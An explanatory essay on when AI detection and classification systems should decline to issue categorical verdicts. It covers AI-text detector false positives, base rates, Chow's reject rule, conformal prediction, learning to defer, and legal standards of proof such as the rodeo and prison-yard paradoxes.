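# When an AI system should refuse to issue a categorical judgment on probabilistic evidence

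## Scores, thresholds and verdicts

Schools, police forces and online platforms use AI systems to help judge whether a person has broken a rule. These systems compare an essay, a face or a message with statistical patterns in earlier examples and output a number. The institution needs a yes or a no, because a student either faces a misconduct hearing or does not. A person or a program has to turn the number into an answer, and it is an open question when the AI system itself should decline to do so.

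*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a biology student who hands in a fluent, orderly essay for an assignment that forbids AI help. The instructor pastes the essay into an AI-text detector, sees the result "98% AI-generated", and has to decide whether to accuse the student.

### What the number measures

The 98% is a score, meaning the number a system outputs for a case, whatever that number represents. It may be the chance that AI wrote this essay, as most people would assume, but Schnell lists other possibilities: an internal model value rescaled to look like a probability, a rank within some reference collection, or the share of sentences that look machine-made. The same percentage can mean different things in different products. According to NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025), Turnitin's percentage reflects how much of the text the software judges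 to be AI-generated, while GPTZero's is a likelihood that AI generated the work.

A score is a calibrated probability if about 80% of the cases scored 80% turn out positive, and likewise at every other level. Many useful scores fail this test. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) ran Jev, a model that answers fixed questions with probabilities, on 195,857 police accounts of Texas road crashes. Jev ranked the cases well, tending to give likelier cases higher probabilities, but its probabilities overstated how common the events were. Adjusting them against human readings of the same accounts cut the calibration error by a factor of 3.3. Rafe and Das also ran two large language models for comparison, and only one was calibrated without adjustment. So it seems that somebody has to check each model against cases with known answers.

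### Thresholds and false positives

A verdict is a categorical statement about a case, such as "this essay is AI-written", and a threshold is the score above which a system or an institution issues one. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms and more misses. *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions*, by Maria Lungu and Steven Johnson of the University of Virginia in The Conversation, compares the threshold to the setting on a control knob and points out that vendors or agencies often choose it quietly. The right setting depends on how bad each kind of error is, which no detector can determine from an essay's text.

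The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the system wrongly flags. Measuring it requires cases known to be innocent, and for AI writing, older text can supply them. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports tests of two detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays that applicants submitted before the release of ChatGPT. Both had low false positive rates when only the label "AI" counted as a flag. GPTZero's rate on the same essays rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted the label "mixed" and accepted less confident results.

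*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that, at one fixed threshold, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9% of original academic texts from 2023–2025. Some of those writers may have used AI, so the false positive rates could be much lower.

Nor does a detector have one false positive rate for all texts. Many detectors average some statistic over the tokens of a passage (words or pieces of words), and an average over few tokens swings more widely than an average over many, so more human passages stray across a fixed line. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, derive the size of the effect. If a threshold has false positive rate $\alpha$ on passages of $n_0$ tokens, and the average score of human text doesn't change with length, then on passages of $n$ tokens the rate is

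$$\alpha(n) = 1-\Phi\left(z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{n/n_0}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z_{1-\alpha}$ is how many standard deviations the threshold lies above the human average at length $n_0$. A rate of 1% becomes 5% at half the length and 12.2% at a quarter. On real text, they set a threshold for the detector Binoculars at 200 tokens, aiming for 5%, and it flagged 29.4% of human passages of 10 tokens. Two other detectors drifted the opposite way, to below 2%, because their average score for human text falls as passages get shorter. Those two wrongly flagged fewer people but also lost most of their power to catch AI text.

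The false-positive rate also varies between writers, and Garland (2026) argues in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that better engineering cannot remove this variation. Garland measures the distance between a student's writing and AI output on a scale from 0 (statistically identical) to 1 (no overlap). Suppose a share $\pi$ of students lies within distance $\delta$ of AI output. Then any detector that works from a single text and catches a share $\beta$ of AI texts must wrongly flag, on average, at least $\pi(\beta-\delta)$ of honest work. If 10% of students are within 0.05 and the detector catches 80% of AI texts, each of those students faces a false-positive rate of at least 75%, and the average across all students is at least 7.5%. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The low rates on the old admissions essays suggest that the overlap is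 small for some detectors and some kinds of writing. But the average can be low even when a detector flags a few people nearly every time.

### Base rates

The false positive rate is the chance that an innocent student is flagged. The instructor wants to know how likely a flagged student is to be innocent. Calculating that also requires the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are truly positive, even when the false positive rate is accurate.

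Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector that catches 90% of AI-written essays and has a false positive rate of 1%. If AI wrote 5% of the essays, there are 500 to find, and the detector flags 450 of them. It also flags 1% of the 9,500 honest essays, which is 95. If AI wrote only 1%, the balance changes:

| Base rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
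|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 450 of 500 | 95 of 9,500 | 83% |
| 1% | 90 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 48% |

A panel's standard of proof is how strong the support for a claim must be before the panel may act on it. If the standard is "more likely than not", the panel could perhaps rely on a flag at the first university, but not at the second, where more than half of the flagged students are innocent. The tool would display the same result at both universities.

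The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the tool's evidence separately from the base rate. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the accusation is true than if it is false, which for a flag here is 90% divided by 1%, or 90. By Bayes' theorem, multiplying the odds before the test by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. At a base rate of 5%, the odds start at 1 to 19 and end at 90 to 19, which is the 83% in the table. For 95% of this tool's flags to be right, AI would have to have written about 17% of the essays, and for 99%, more than half. Schnell works through a weaker detector, with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate. Its flags are right 16% of the time at a base rate of 1%, and 95% of the time when AI wrote half the essays.

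This causes trouble even for calibrated scores, because calibration holds for a particular mix of cases. If the vendor calibrated the 98% score from the opening case on a collection that was half human and half AI, the score corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 49. In a class where 5% of essays are AI-written, the same score gives a probability of about 72% that the essay is AI-written, and where 1% are, about 33%. (This assumes that the writing itself resembles the vendor's collection, which is optimistic.) An instructor rarely knows the base rate in a class, and neither does the vendor, yet any probability a detector displays depends on an assumed base rate.

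The figures in the table are also averages over all flagged essays. A flag is weaker evidence than average when the essay barely crossed the threshold, and stronger when the essay scored far above it. A reliable score therefore provides information that a flag alone does not.

### Four things a system can output

Given an essay, a detector can output a verdict, a score, a description of the evidence, or a statement that it cannot tell.

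Verdicts tend to go further than the evidence supports. Schnell separates four claims that people often run together: that a text resembles machine output, that a machine produced it, that the student used AI, and that the student broke the rules. Each claim needs evidence beyond what supports the one before it. NPR spoke to Zi Shi, an Ohio high school student whose first language is Mandarin, after GPTZero flagged one of his assignments as possibly AI-generated. His teacher suggested that Grammarly, a writing aid that uses AI to correct grammar, might have triggered the flag. Shi said he had written the piece himself and used Grammarly only to clean it up. If so, the detector may have picked up traces of AI in work that was still his own, and whether he broke a rule depends on what the assignment allowed.

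A score lets the reader choose the threshold, which helps only if the reader knows what the score measures and what base rate it assumes. A vendor could instead report a likelihood ratio and let the school supply the base rate, though that is a lot to expect of a busy teacher.

Some systems describe the evidence. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *NotAI.AI*, built a detector that gives a short explanation of which signals pushed its result up or down, including sentence-level predictability and readability. Two language models acting as judges rated 94.5–98.6% of the explanations as faithful to the detector's evidence. This tests whether an explanation matches the detector's workings, so a faithful explanation would pass even if the flag were false. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, favour replacing the single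 recommendation with competing hypotheses and the evidence for and against each. For the biology essay, these might be "AI wrote it" and "a careful student wrote it in a conventional style". Because it is a position paper, it doesn't establish whether teachers would judge better with such a display.

The fourth output is rarer. Janga and Zhan built a rule that returns "insufficient evidence at this length". They group passages by length, set a separate threshold for each group to keep the false positive rate at 5%, and estimate the share of AI text the detector still catches. If the upper end of that estimate is below a chosen minimum, the rule returns "insufficient evidence" for every passage in the group. With the minimum at 80%, this happened for all three detectors at every length tested, up to 200 tokens. With the minimum at 50%, only Binoculars at 200 tokens gave results, and it caught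 59% of AI texts.

That greatly reduces coverage, the share of cases on which a system issues a verdict. Researchers usually weigh coverage against selective risk, the error rate among the cases that get a verdict. Selective risk can mislead when true positives are rare. In the university with a base rate of 1%, the detector makes 99 false flags and misses 10 AI-written essays. If it issues a verdict on every essay, its error rate is only about 1.1%, even though more than half of its accusations are wrong. Rafe and Das found the same problem with rare crash types, and they use only the flagged cases to calculate how much human checking a system needs.

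### Declining a verdict and withholding information

From here on, abstention means declining to issue a verdict. The literature on language models often defines it differently. For example, *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as refusing to answer a query, and treats it as a spectrum that includes expressing uncertainty and giving conflicting conclusions. For accusations, it helps to separate whether the system issued a verdict from whether it disclosed what it found. A detector can abstain from calling an essay AI-written and still report its score, the passages the score is based on, and its false positive rate on similar texts. The accused may need this information more than the accuser does, since a student can't contest a score she hasn't seen.

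Deferral means abstaining and passing the case to a named person or process. John Grady, a teacher in Ohio whom NPR interviewed, runs every essay through GPTZero and looks further when the score passes 50%. He checks the revision history to see how long the student spent and how many edits they made, and then asks the student about it. His threshold triggers a search for corroboration, meaning independent evidence about the same individual that supports the score.

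### Who issued the verdict

Another teacher in the same report, by contrast, treated a score as a verdict. Ailsa Ostovitz, a 17-year-old in Maryland, received a message with a screenshot showing a 30.76% probability that she had used AI on a writing assignment. She denied it and asked the teacher to try another detector. The teacher docked her grade, and later said they had never seen her reply. After meeting with her mother, the teacher no longer believed that Ostovitz had used AI, according to the mother. If the number was a calibrated probability, Ostovitz was more than twice as likely not to have used AI as to have used it. The school district said it advises staff not to rely on such tools at all.

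A verdict can come from the tool, when it prints "AI-generated", from a person who reads a score, or from an institution's automatic rule, such as a policy that sends every essay above 80% to a hearing. Vendors often add a disclaimer about how results should be used. Turnitin states that its result should not be the "sole basis for adverse actions against a student". Whether such a disclaimer is followed depends on who uses the result and under what rules.

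The Court of Justice of the European Union faced this problem in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). A lender had turned down a woman's loan application after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy and refused to reveal the factors and their weights. It said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions. A system that abstains openly also leaves the verdict to others, but it shows them the evidence.

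The CJEU rejected that division of labour. EU data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that when a score plays such a "determining role", producing the score is itself the decision. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the bank wouldn't know how the score was produced and the scoring company wouldn't have to explain it.

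The ruling concerns credit and one article of one law, and it doesn't make every score a verdict. Grady's use of GPTZero would probably fall outside its reasoning, because what he does next depends on the revision history and on what the student tells him. But the ruling's test, how closely the final outcome follows the score, applies fairly well in other settings. An institution can measure this by counting how often its staff overrule a high score.

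## Decision theory: when declining costs less than deciding

Decision theory compares options by their expected cost, which is the cost of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. For an accusation, let $p$ be the calibrated probability that the student broke the rule, $a$ the cost of accusing an innocent student, and $b$ the cost of clearing a guilty one. Correct verdicts cost nothing. Accusing then has an expected cost of $(1-p)a$ and clearing has an expected cost of $pb$, so accusing is cheaper when

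$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If a false accusation is ten times as bad as a missed violation, the threshold for accusing someone is a 10/11 probability of a violation, or about 0.91. The threshold depends only on this ratio, so an observer can work out the ratio from the threshold. A school that accuses at 80% acts as though a false accusation were four times as bad as a miss, while one that accuses at 50% treats the two errors as equally bad.

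### Chow's rule

With $a = 10$ and $b = 1$, both verdicts have an expected loss of 0.91 when the probability is 0.91. This is the highest expected loss that the better verdict can have at any probability. Abstaining is worth considering if its loss is lower than that.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, count two papers by Chow, from 1957 and 1970, among the earliest studies of the option to abstain. The later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, describes the best rejection rule for a pattern-recognition system, still called Chow's rule. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give a form that works for any costs, in which the system returns the verdict with the lowest expected cost unless abstaining would cost less.

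Let $d$ be the cost of abstaining, and suppose for now that it is the same whether or not the student is guilty. Accusing beats abstaining when $(1-p)a < d$, and clearing beats abstaining when $pb < d$. So the system should

- accuse when $p > 1 - d/a$,
- clear when $p < d/b$,
- abstain in between.

There is something in between only if $d/b$ is smaller than $1 - d/a$, which rearranges to

$$d < \frac{ab}{a+b}$$

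With $a = 10$, $b = 1$ and $d = 0.5$, the system clears below 0.5, accuses above 0.95 and abstains from 0.5 to 0.95. Without the option to abstain, it would clear a student at 0.7 and accuse one at 0.93, with an expected loss of 0.7 in each case. Abstaining reduces that loss to 0.5. If $d$ were only 0.1, the system would abstain from 0.1 to 0.99. If $d$ were 0.8, it would abstain only from 0.8 to 0.92, and if $d$ were above 0.91, it would never abstain.

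The band in this example isn't centred on 50%. A system that abstains whenever its score is close to 50% is following Chow's rule only if both errors cost the same. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through that special case: if either error costs 1 and abstaining costs 0.2, the system abstains between 0.2 and 0.8. Above 0.8, it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. So a score doesn't have to be accurate everywhere, as long as it puts each case on the correct side of the two thresholds. (Some tests of language models use the same algebra, deducting enough points for wrong answers that guessing pays only above a stated confidence.)

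### Setting an error limit instead of a cost

Many institutions would struggle to assign a value to $d$. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where it's hard to say how bad either a mistake or a handover would be. They instead ask the user for a maximum error rate and look for the threshold that lets the system answer as many cases as possible without exceeding it.

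This approach, selective classification, is evaluated by coverage, the share of cases the system decides, and selective risk, its average loss on those cases. Loosening the threshold raises coverage and usually raises selective risk too. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. The curve depends only on how the system ranks cases, so a score that isn't a probability can still produce a good curve.

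Choosing a threshold from the curve takes some care, because a low error rate on a test sample may be luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv sort a sample of labelled cases by the system's confidence, try a threshold, and count the errors among the cases above it. They then calculate the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few errors. If that rate is under the limit, they loosen the threshold, and otherwise they tighten it, halving the search range each time. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, allowing a 0.1% chance that the true error rate would exceed the calculated bound. About 5,000 images went into choosing the threshold and another 5,000 into checking it:

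| Error limit | Error on fresh images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 5% | 4.86% | 96.0% |

The same network had an error rate of about 6.5% when it classified every image, so refusing about a fifth of them removed most of the errors.

An error limit is harder to guarantee for accusations, because it has to apply to the accusations themselves. As in the example of the university with a 1% base rate, a detector can have a tiny overall error rate while most of its flags are wrong. Certifying a low error rate among flags also takes many flagged essays of known authorship. To be 99.9% sure that fewer than 1% of accusations are false at a single fixed threshold, a university would need 688 such essays without one mistake among them, and few universities have anything close to that.

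An error limit of zero is worse still. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied systems that must never err, in an idealised setting where a perfect classifier exists. The best strategy is to answer only when all the classifiers that fit the training data agree. For some common types of classifier, some populations force any such system to abstain every time. Such systems can answer often under more favourable conditions, but a school that demands a guarantee of no false accusations may get a tool that never accuses anyone.

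Setting an error limit doesn't avoid the question of costs either. Franc and colleagues proved that the same kind of strategy is optimal for minimising total cost, maximising coverage under an error limit, and minimising error at a required coverage. The strategy ranks cases by the expected cost of their best verdict and abstains when that cost exceeds a cut-off, which acts as $d$. A school that sets an error limit therefore also sets a cost of abstaining, whether or not anyone has calculated it.

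### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction produces a set of labels that remain plausible for a case. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the procedure, which would look like this for an essay detector and a 10% error rate:

1. Collect 500 essays whose authorship is known and which played no part in training the detector.
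2. For each essay, take 1 minus the probability that the detector gave to the correct label. A high number means the detector was badly wrong.
3. Sort the 500 numbers and take the 451st smallest as the cut-off. (For $n$ essays and error rate $\alpha$, the position is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.)
4. For a new essay, calculate the same number for each possible label, and keep the labels at or below the cut-off.

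Suppose the cut-off is 0.7, so that a label stays if the detector gives it a probability of at least 30%. An essay scored 98% AI keeps only the label "AI", while an essay scored 60% AI keeps both "AI" and "human", which amounts to abstaining.

The set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time if the new essay comes from the same population as the 500. In that case, the essay's number for the correct label is equally likely to fall at any of 501 places in the order, so the chance that it falls among the lowest 451 is 451/501, just over 90%. This guarantee holds however bad the detector is, but a useless detector produces many sets that contain both labels.

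But the 90% is an average over cases. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. A system whose sets always contain the truth for group A and never for group B meets the guarantee exactly. Calibrating each group separately fixes this for groups the institution can identify, but an exact guarantee for each person is impossible without assumptions about the population (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019, *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*).

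The average error rate also includes the abstentions. A set with both labels can't be wrong, so all the errors fall on the cases with a verdict. If half the essays keep both labels and the overall error rate is 10%, then 20% of the verdicts are wrong. Someone who hears "90% guaranteed" and sees the single label "AI" could easily miss this.

A different version comes closer to what an accused person needs because it calibrates on innocent cases alone, which limits the false positive rate. Angelopoulos and Bates applied it to a model that flags toxic comments. With the limit set at flagging 10% of harmless comments, it caught 70% of the toxic ones. The share of flags that are right still depends on the base rate. If 5% of comments were toxic, only about 27% of the flags would be right.

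Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, tested a related system on 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. It predicted from the facts of each case whether the Court had found a violation, and sent uncertain cases to a human. After tuning, it was right on 96.8% of the cases it decided itself, and it sent a human 96.3% of the cases it would otherwise have got wrong. Since the remaining errors came to 0.5% of all cases, the system must have decided only about one case in six. The Court had found a violation in 89.8% of the cases, so always answering "violation" would have been right that often. Saka also counts a tool that escalates every case as a failure, because it takes up the lawyer's time and adds the cost of the model.

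### When a person takes over the case

Deferral passes the case to someone who may also be wrong, so research on learning to defer includes that person's accuracy in the decision rule. In the simplest version, which *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) sets out, all errors carry the same penalty and consulting the expert carries none. The system should then defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the system's best guess. An expert with information the model lacks, such as a teacher who has checked an essay's revision history, can be more accurate than even an excellent model.

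One way to apply the rule is to train a second model to predict when the expert will be right, then compare its confidence with the classifier's. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) describes this method and gives an example in which it fails. A classifier trained alone is trained to perform reasonably well on every case, when it would do better if training focused on the cases that won't go to the expert.

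*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) defines the cost of deferring as the expert's error plus a further penalty. Suppose a review costs $c$, and the reviewer wrongly accuses a share $f$ of innocent students and clears a share $m$ of guilty ones. Then

$$d(p) = c + (1-p)fa + pmb$$

With $a = 10$ and $b = 1$ as before, suppose a review costs 0.2 and the reviewer wrongly accuses 5% of innocent students and misses 20% of guilty ones. The system should then defer when the probability of guilt is between 0.54 and 0.96. If the reviewer wrongly accuses 20% of innocent students, the band narrows to between 0.79 and 0.95. Both results assume the reviewer is equally reliable on easy and hard cases, which is unlikely. If the reviewer confirms every accusation, deferral is pointless because it has the same cost as accusing, plus the cost of the review. Counting how often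 staff overrule a high score is therefore also a way to check whether deferral is worthwhile.

A single measurement of the reviewer won't stay accurate for long, either. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) cites workload and fatigue as reasons that experts' accuracy and availability change. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats review capacity as limited, so the cost of deferring a case depends on how busy the reviewers are.

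A system that defers only when deferring costs less than deciding will stop deferring once the cost is high enough. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment that varied the fee for consulting outside experts. The system consulted them every time when there was no fee, 39.9% of the time at a fee of 1.6, and never at the highest fee, 6.4. At that fee, always deferring would have cost about twice as much as never deferring.

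### When the probability is wrong

Chow's rule assumes that $p$ is correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that errors in the estimated probabilities stop the rule from giving the best trade-off between mistakes and rejections, and proposes a separate threshold for each class as a partial remedy.

The errors can be large enough to change the decision. Depending on the base rate, the biology essay's 98% score could mean a corrected probability of about 72% in one class and 33% in another. With the costs in the first example ($a = 10$, $b = 1$, $d = 0.5$), an instructor who treats the 98% as the probability accuses the student. An instructor who uses the corrected probability abstains in the first class and clears the student in the second.

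Saka found a similar problem when combining a language model's judgments of separate facts into one probability. The combination started from the 89.8% base rate, but only half of the 200 test cases were violations. For Claude Opus 4.8, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies rose from about 0.16 to 0.46, although the model still ranked the cases almost as well as before. After the change, a fixed threshold of 0.95 would have corresponded to a quite different actual frequency of violations.

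High thresholds also require finer probabilities than some systems provide. If a false accusation is 200 times as bad as abstaining, the system should accuse only above 0.995. The crash-report model that Rafe and Das tested gives probabilities to two decimal places, so it cannot report a value between 0.99 and 1.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, where a model can't tell the classes apart, from novelty, where a case is unlike anything in the training data. Chow's rule handles ambiguity because ambiguous cases get middling probabilities, but a novel case can get a very high one. Many classifiers learn only what separates the classes, so their scores don't measure how unusual a case is. An essay in a style absent from a detector's training data might score 98% and fall outside the abstention band. Catching it requires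 a separate check for novelty before anyone looks at the score.

Conformal prediction has the same weakness, since its guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same population as the calibration cases. Angelopoulos and Bates describe reweighting the calibration cases when the mix has changed, for instance when a set of medical scans goes from half infants to mostly adults. This works only if we know how the mix changed and if the relationship between the evidence and the answer stayed the same. Neither condition is safe to assume for AI-written essays, since both students and AI models keep changing how they write.

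### When nobody has agreed on the costs

Some researchers assume a value for $d$. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) sets the cost of abstaining to zero for a system that checks scientific claims. Under Chow's rule, such a system would abstain on every case short of certainty. This one still answers questions because the paper sets its confidence threshold separately and reports results at different levels of coverage. Leaving $d$ at zero is harmless in a study like that, but an institution that has to pick one threshold can't leave it there.

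*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) replaces the costs with separate caps on the shares of true positives and true negatives that the system may decline to classify. This could suit an institution that knows how many cases its staff can review. Somebody still has to choose the caps, and that choice favours one error over the other.

Disagreement about how much worse a false accusation is than a miss often matters less than it seems. Suppose one member of a panel thinks it is 5 times as bad, another thinks it is 20 times as bad, and both consider abstaining half as bad as a miss. The first would accuse a student when the probability of guilt is above 0.90, the second when it is above 0.975, and both would clear the student below 0.5. Both would therefore abstain at 0.7, and they would disagree only between 0.90 and 0.975. Disagreement about the cost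 of abstaining, $d$, is more serious because it moves the thresholds for both accusing and clearing.

The school pays for the reviewer's time, but a false accusation mostly harms the student. A school that counts only its own costs will therefore set $a$ too low relative to $d$ and accuse too readily.

### When waiting is itself a penalty

Abstaining can harm innocent people if a platform freezes an account until someone reviews it, or police hold a suspect while they look for corroboration. The harm grows the longer the wait lasts, and it may fall more heavily on some groups than on others. A constant $d$ does not capture these differences, but *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection cost that varies from case to case.

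Suppose a review costs 0.1 and each day of a frozen account does 0.4 of harm to an innocent user, with $a = 10$ and $b = 1$ as before. Freezing a guilty user's account costs nothing. Abstaining for $t$ days then has an expected cost of $0.1 + 0.4t(1-p)$, which gives these thresholds:

| Days frozen | Clear below | Accuse above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
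| 25 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

For a user at 0.7, a one-day freeze is better than either verdict. If the freeze would last ten days, the platform should clear the user, but a platform that assumed a flat loss of 0.5 would keep the account frozen. A 25-day freeze harms an innocent user as much as a false accusation does, and at that length abstention is never the best option.

The last column shows that, under the rule, slower reviews justify accusing people on weaker evidence. This isn't a good reason to abandon the rule, because it compares only the options it is given, and the institution can partly control how much harm abstaining does by adding better ones. For example, the platform could leave the account open during the review or block only the feature that caused the complaint, which would lower $d$ and widen the band again.

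A defender of the rule can answer the other disputes over costs similarly. An institution that gives up on the calculation still has to accuse, clear or delay, and its thresholds still imply costs that nobody has examined. It would do better to estimate $d$ by slipping cases with known answers into the queue to measure reviewers' errors, taking waiting times from its own records, and asking people it later cleared how much the wait harmed them. The estimates will be rough, but a range is enough to identify the cases where the uncertainty matters.

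This answers the objections about costs well, but it doesn't correct a wrong probability. If a score corresponds to a 98% probability in the vendor's collection but 33% in the classroom, even a perfect estimate of $d$ gives the wrong threshold for the score. Correcting the probability takes local cases with known answers, and an institution that has none can't tell which side of the threshold a student is on.

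## Legal philosophy: whether a high probability is enough for a verdict

If an institution has calibrated its probabilities against local cases and weighted each kind of error sensibly, decision theory recommends a verdict against anyone whose probability of guilt exceeds the resulting threshold. Many legal philosophers disagree because they think evidence can make guilt very probable without justifying a verdict, even when the probability is perfectly calibrated. Their opponents, legal probabilists, think that proving a claim just means showing that its probability exceeds some threshold.

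### The standards of proof

Different legal decisions require different strengths of evidence:

| Standard | Typical use | Rough meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | A brief police stop in the US | Specific facts that suggest a crime, more than a hunch |
| Probable cause | An arrest or search warrant in the US | A fair probability of a crime, or of finding evidence |
| Balance of probabilities | Most civil cases | More likely than not |
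| Clear and convincing evidence | Some serious civil cases, such as ending parental rights in the US | Highly probable |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal convictions | No reasonable doubt remains |

The balance of probabilities is the only standard of proof with an obvious numerical meaning, which is a probability above 50%. Judges and jurors who put numbers on the other standards disagree widely, and courts mostly refuse to specify a number.

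The 50% standard in civil cases involves more than a probability calculation. In *Lessons in Mathematics* (2025), Richard Niall, the Chief Justice of the Australian state of Victoria, explains that civil courts want stronger evidence for more serious allegations, and that a judge must actually be persuaded that the event happened. In criminal trials, the High Court of Australia has let jurors decide which doubts are reasonable.

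Niall objects that a number for "beyond reasonable doubt" would openly tolerate convicting a certain percentage of innocent people, but any standard short of certainty tolerates this, whether or not anyone states the percentage. If courts convicted only when the probability of guilt was above 95%, and the probabilities were calibrated, fewer than 5% of convictions would be wrong, because most of the people convicted would be well above the threshold.

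A better reason for caution is that numbers can draw attention away from the rest of the evidence. In the Californian case *People v Collins* (1968), witnesses to a robbery described a blonde white woman with a ponytail and a black man with a beard and moustache in a yellow car. The prosecutor had a mathematics teacher multiply six assumed frequencies, such as 1 in 10 for yellow cars, to get a 1 in 12 million chance that a random couple would fit the description. The jury convicted, and the state's Supreme Court overturned the verdict. There was no evidence for the frequencies, and they weren't independent, since many men with beards also have moustaches.

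The prosecutor also treated the rarity of such couples as proof of guilt. If the robbers were one of 6 million couples in the region, the expected number of innocent couples who also matched would be about 0.5, so the match alone would make the probability of guilt about two in three. Niall accepts that bad mathematics should be corrected with better mathematics, but agrees with the legal scholar Laurence Tribe that letting an algorithm replace a judge's own persuasion would dehumanise trials.

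The English jurist William Blackstone made an early statement about error costs in the 1760s, when he wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold for convicting is about 91%, as it was for accusing a student at the same cost ratio. People also read the maxim as a target for the number of each error, which is a different demand. Suppose a court convicts 90% of guilty defendants and 1% of innocent ones:

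| Guilty defendants per 1,000 | Guilty people acquitted | Innocent people convicted |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 90 | 1 |
| 500 | 50 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 9 |

The court behaves the same way in every row but meets the ten-to-one target exactly in only one. In *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt Doesn't Exist*, Allen and Elliott-Smith (2026) make a related argument against reducing proof to a number. Plea bargains, dropped charges and diversion programmes change the mix of guilty and innocent people who reach trial, and rules of evidence differ between places. They conclude that the standard exists only as something that emerges from the whole criminal process.

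This is a good argument against expecting one number to set the balance of errors. It is a weaker argument against using a number in a single case, because the 91% threshold depends only on how bad each kind of error is, not on who else is on trial.

### The rodeo and the prison yard

The best-known objection to probabilism comes from cases where the probability is high and nobody disputes it. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen introduced one in 1977, and Lewis Ross gives a version with simple numbers in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*. A rodeo's organisers sue John for getting in without paying. Of the 1,000 people in the seats, only 300 had paid, and the organisers issued no tickets. A photograph shows that John was there, and the court has no other evidence about him.

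Since 700 of the 1,000 were gatecrashers, the probability that John was one of them is 70%. The civil standard requires more than 50%, so he should lose. By the same reasoning, the organisers could sue everybody in the seats and win every time, including against the 300 who paid.

In the criminal version, 100 prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack a guard. The other takes no part, and no evidence shows which prisoner that was. Each prisoner is therefore 99% likely to be guilty. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, as in Blackstone's ratio, convicting any one prisoner has an expected loss of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, and acquitting has an expected loss of 0.99. A court that minimised expected loss would convict all 100, knowing that one was innocent.

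Most people are reluctant to convict someone on statistical evidence alone, even when it makes guilt 99% likely. Yet courts sometimes convict on the word of one eyewitness, who may well be less than 99% reliable. Philosophers call this puzzle the proof paradox. It concerns bare statistical evidence, which gives a probability based only on a person's membership in a group. For example, if an anonymous school survey found that 70% of a class had broken the rules by using AI on an essay, each student in the class would be more likely than not to have done so.

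### What the statistics might be missing

The philosophers David Enoch and Levi Spectre and the legal scholar Talia Fisher argue that bare statistics lack sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if you wouldn't have held it had it been false. If John had paid, the organisers would have had the same photograph and practically the same count, so their evidence is insensitive. An eyewitness's report that she saw him climb the fence is sensitive, because she probably wouldn't have made it if he had paid.

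Enoch, Spectre and Fisher care about this mainly because of incentives. If John will lose in court whether or not he pays, the threat of being sued gives him no reason to pay. A prisoner deciding whether to join the attack is in the same position. Ross doubts that such cases are common enough to change anyone's behaviour. The worry seems more realistic for a school that screens every essay, because a student whose honest work always gets flagged has less reason to be honest.

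But sensitivity is too strict a requirement for each individual verdict. Suppose several honest witnesses all make the same mistake and an innocent woman goes to prison. The jury believed she was guilty when she wasn't, so its belief wasn't sensitive, but convicting her was the rational response to the evidence. Defenders of sensitivity can instead ask whether the method behind a verdict usually produces sensitive beliefs, but then they have to say which verdicts come from the same method.

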